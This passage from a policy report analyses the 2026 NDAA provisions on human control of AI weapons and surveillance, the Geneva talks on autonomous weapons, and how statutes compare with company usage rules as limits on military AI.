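The National Defense Authorization Act is the most likely way for any of these ideas to become law, because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9. The AI provisions in that version mostly follow the bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed but include substantial parts of Mark Kelly's, and the Republican majority accepted them into the base text, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

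The Senate text would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would sort systems by risk, test them in realistic conditions and log their failures. The text also adopts Slotkin's three prohibitions without her waiver.

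The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The office that would check whether the weapons work as expected faces a two-thirds cut in this year's Pentagon budget request.

The Senate text looks stronger than Anthropic's contract in the earlier example of an agency that buys a year of location records for an American city. Bloomberg Law reports that the text would bar using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, and working out where each resident worships and sees a doctor is profiling by any ordinary definition. However, the Arms Control Association found the text's surveillance language less specific than the language in other Democratic proposals. The text would also bind only the Pentagon, so the FBI and the immigration agencies could still buy and analyse the records.

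The weapons provisions would not affect most current uses of AI in war. In a June court filing that Just Security cites, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in the Maven targeting system during the Iran war. The system had helped deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes. Many teams presumably worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision. The ban on autonomous killing would not apply as long as a person approved each strike, however little time that person had.

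In Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, called the Senate provision a step forward. But he warned that without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve "the appearance of human control" while actual control erodes.

The House version is looser. It would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to software that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, which would cover systems like Maven. The new policy would have to address subjects such as testing and human intervention, but the Pentagon would decide what to say about them. ARI, which lobbies for AI safeguards, complains in *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* that the House draft contained no stronger requirements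 for human control.

Some groups asked for much more. Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026) urged the House committee to prohibit generative AI that depends on invasive mass data collection. Amnesty says most large commercial models need such data, so the ban would exclude nearly every product the Pentagon has been arguing over.

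The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee's version failed to reach the Senate floor in a vote of 50 to 46, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). Negotiators can still work from the committee's text, and in early October the two chambers were reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging them to include limits on AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). Just Security expected at least some of the limits to survive, with final votes in December or January.

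### What a new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill the present Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must start again. They would be in a better position, because Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, is in line to chair it, and Democrats could bring the surveillance bills to a vote without Republican consent in committee.

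President Trump could veto the final bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Presidents rarely veto the defence bill, because it authorises military pay and equipment, so limits on AI have a better chance inside it than on their own. The House bill's four-vote margin leaves negotiators little room in the present Congress. Democratic control would not bring a ban on AI in targeting either. The summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) from Democratic Senator Slotkin's office begins with a call for the armed forces to speed up their use of AI.

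The new majority could act sooner through its committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified systems. Unlike a supplier, committee members with access to classified information can demand the records, ask who approved a use, and refuse to fund a programme if the answers are bad.

### Geneva

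Many campaigners think the American bills aim too low. On 17 June 2026, 226 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the World Council of Churches, called on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, 2026). They also want to rule out software that only suggests targets, because they think people who review suggestions at great speed end up "rubber-stamping killing". By their standard, Anthropic's work in Maven would have been unacceptable even with both the company's red lines intact.

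The signatories also told companies not to enter or fulfil a contract if they cannot prevent or reduce the risk of abuse. That condition would be hard to meet on any classified network, where the supplier cannot see how its product is used. It is also much stricter than the UN Guiding Principles, which let a company stay in a contract and use its leverage. The statement is not binding, and the companies it names already had military contracts when it came out.

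The signatories released it during a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva, as Palombaro (2026) reported for Vatican News in *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare*. Separate talks on autonomous weapons have been held there for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Diplomats have discussed banning weapons that nobody can adequately control and regulating the rest. They work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

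In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026. The talks had not produced one by the June meeting, and the expert group was due to report to a conference of the convention's members later in the year. The United States has long preferred voluntary principles to a treaty. States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere without the major military powers, as states did with landmines in 1997, but that treaty would not bind the armies that buy most military AI.

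### A statute compared with a company rule

| | Company rule | Pentagon directive | Act of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repeal it | The company alone, or both parties if it is in a contract | The defence secretary | Congress, usually with the president's signature |
| Who can enforce it | The company, if it learns of a breach | The Pentagon | Congress, inspectors general and sometimes the courts |
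| Which suppliers it reaches | One | All that sell to the Pentagon | All that sell to the agencies it covers |

A statute's greatest advantage is that it binds the customer. If Congress bars the Pentagon from using AI for some purpose, the Pentagon gains nothing by changing suppliers. Even the 1986 sanctions law was weaker in this respect, because it bound only American sellers.

A statute would also tighten contracts that companies have already signed. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human control. If Congress required human control of weapons, the clause would forbid uses that the secretary could not permit. Google's "any lawful government purpose" would likewise cover fewer uses, without Google having to ask for a change. Companies could more easily defend a filter that blocked unlawful requests, although the June memorandum could still discourage them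 from building one.

Enforcement is the weaker part of a legal limit. People under secret government surveillance rarely know it, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications. The Pentagon may also fail to follow a law. Amnesty says a May report by the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed that the administration had gutted the systems for reducing civilian harm, which Amnesty calls a violation of US law. A company that learns of a breach and can cut off the service may act within weeks, as Microsoft did after The Guardian's report.

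Company rules also cover customers that Congress does not govern. No bill now before Congress would have kept Unit 8200's archive off Azure, because the customer was a foreign army and the data was stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms of service were the only limit anyone enforced.
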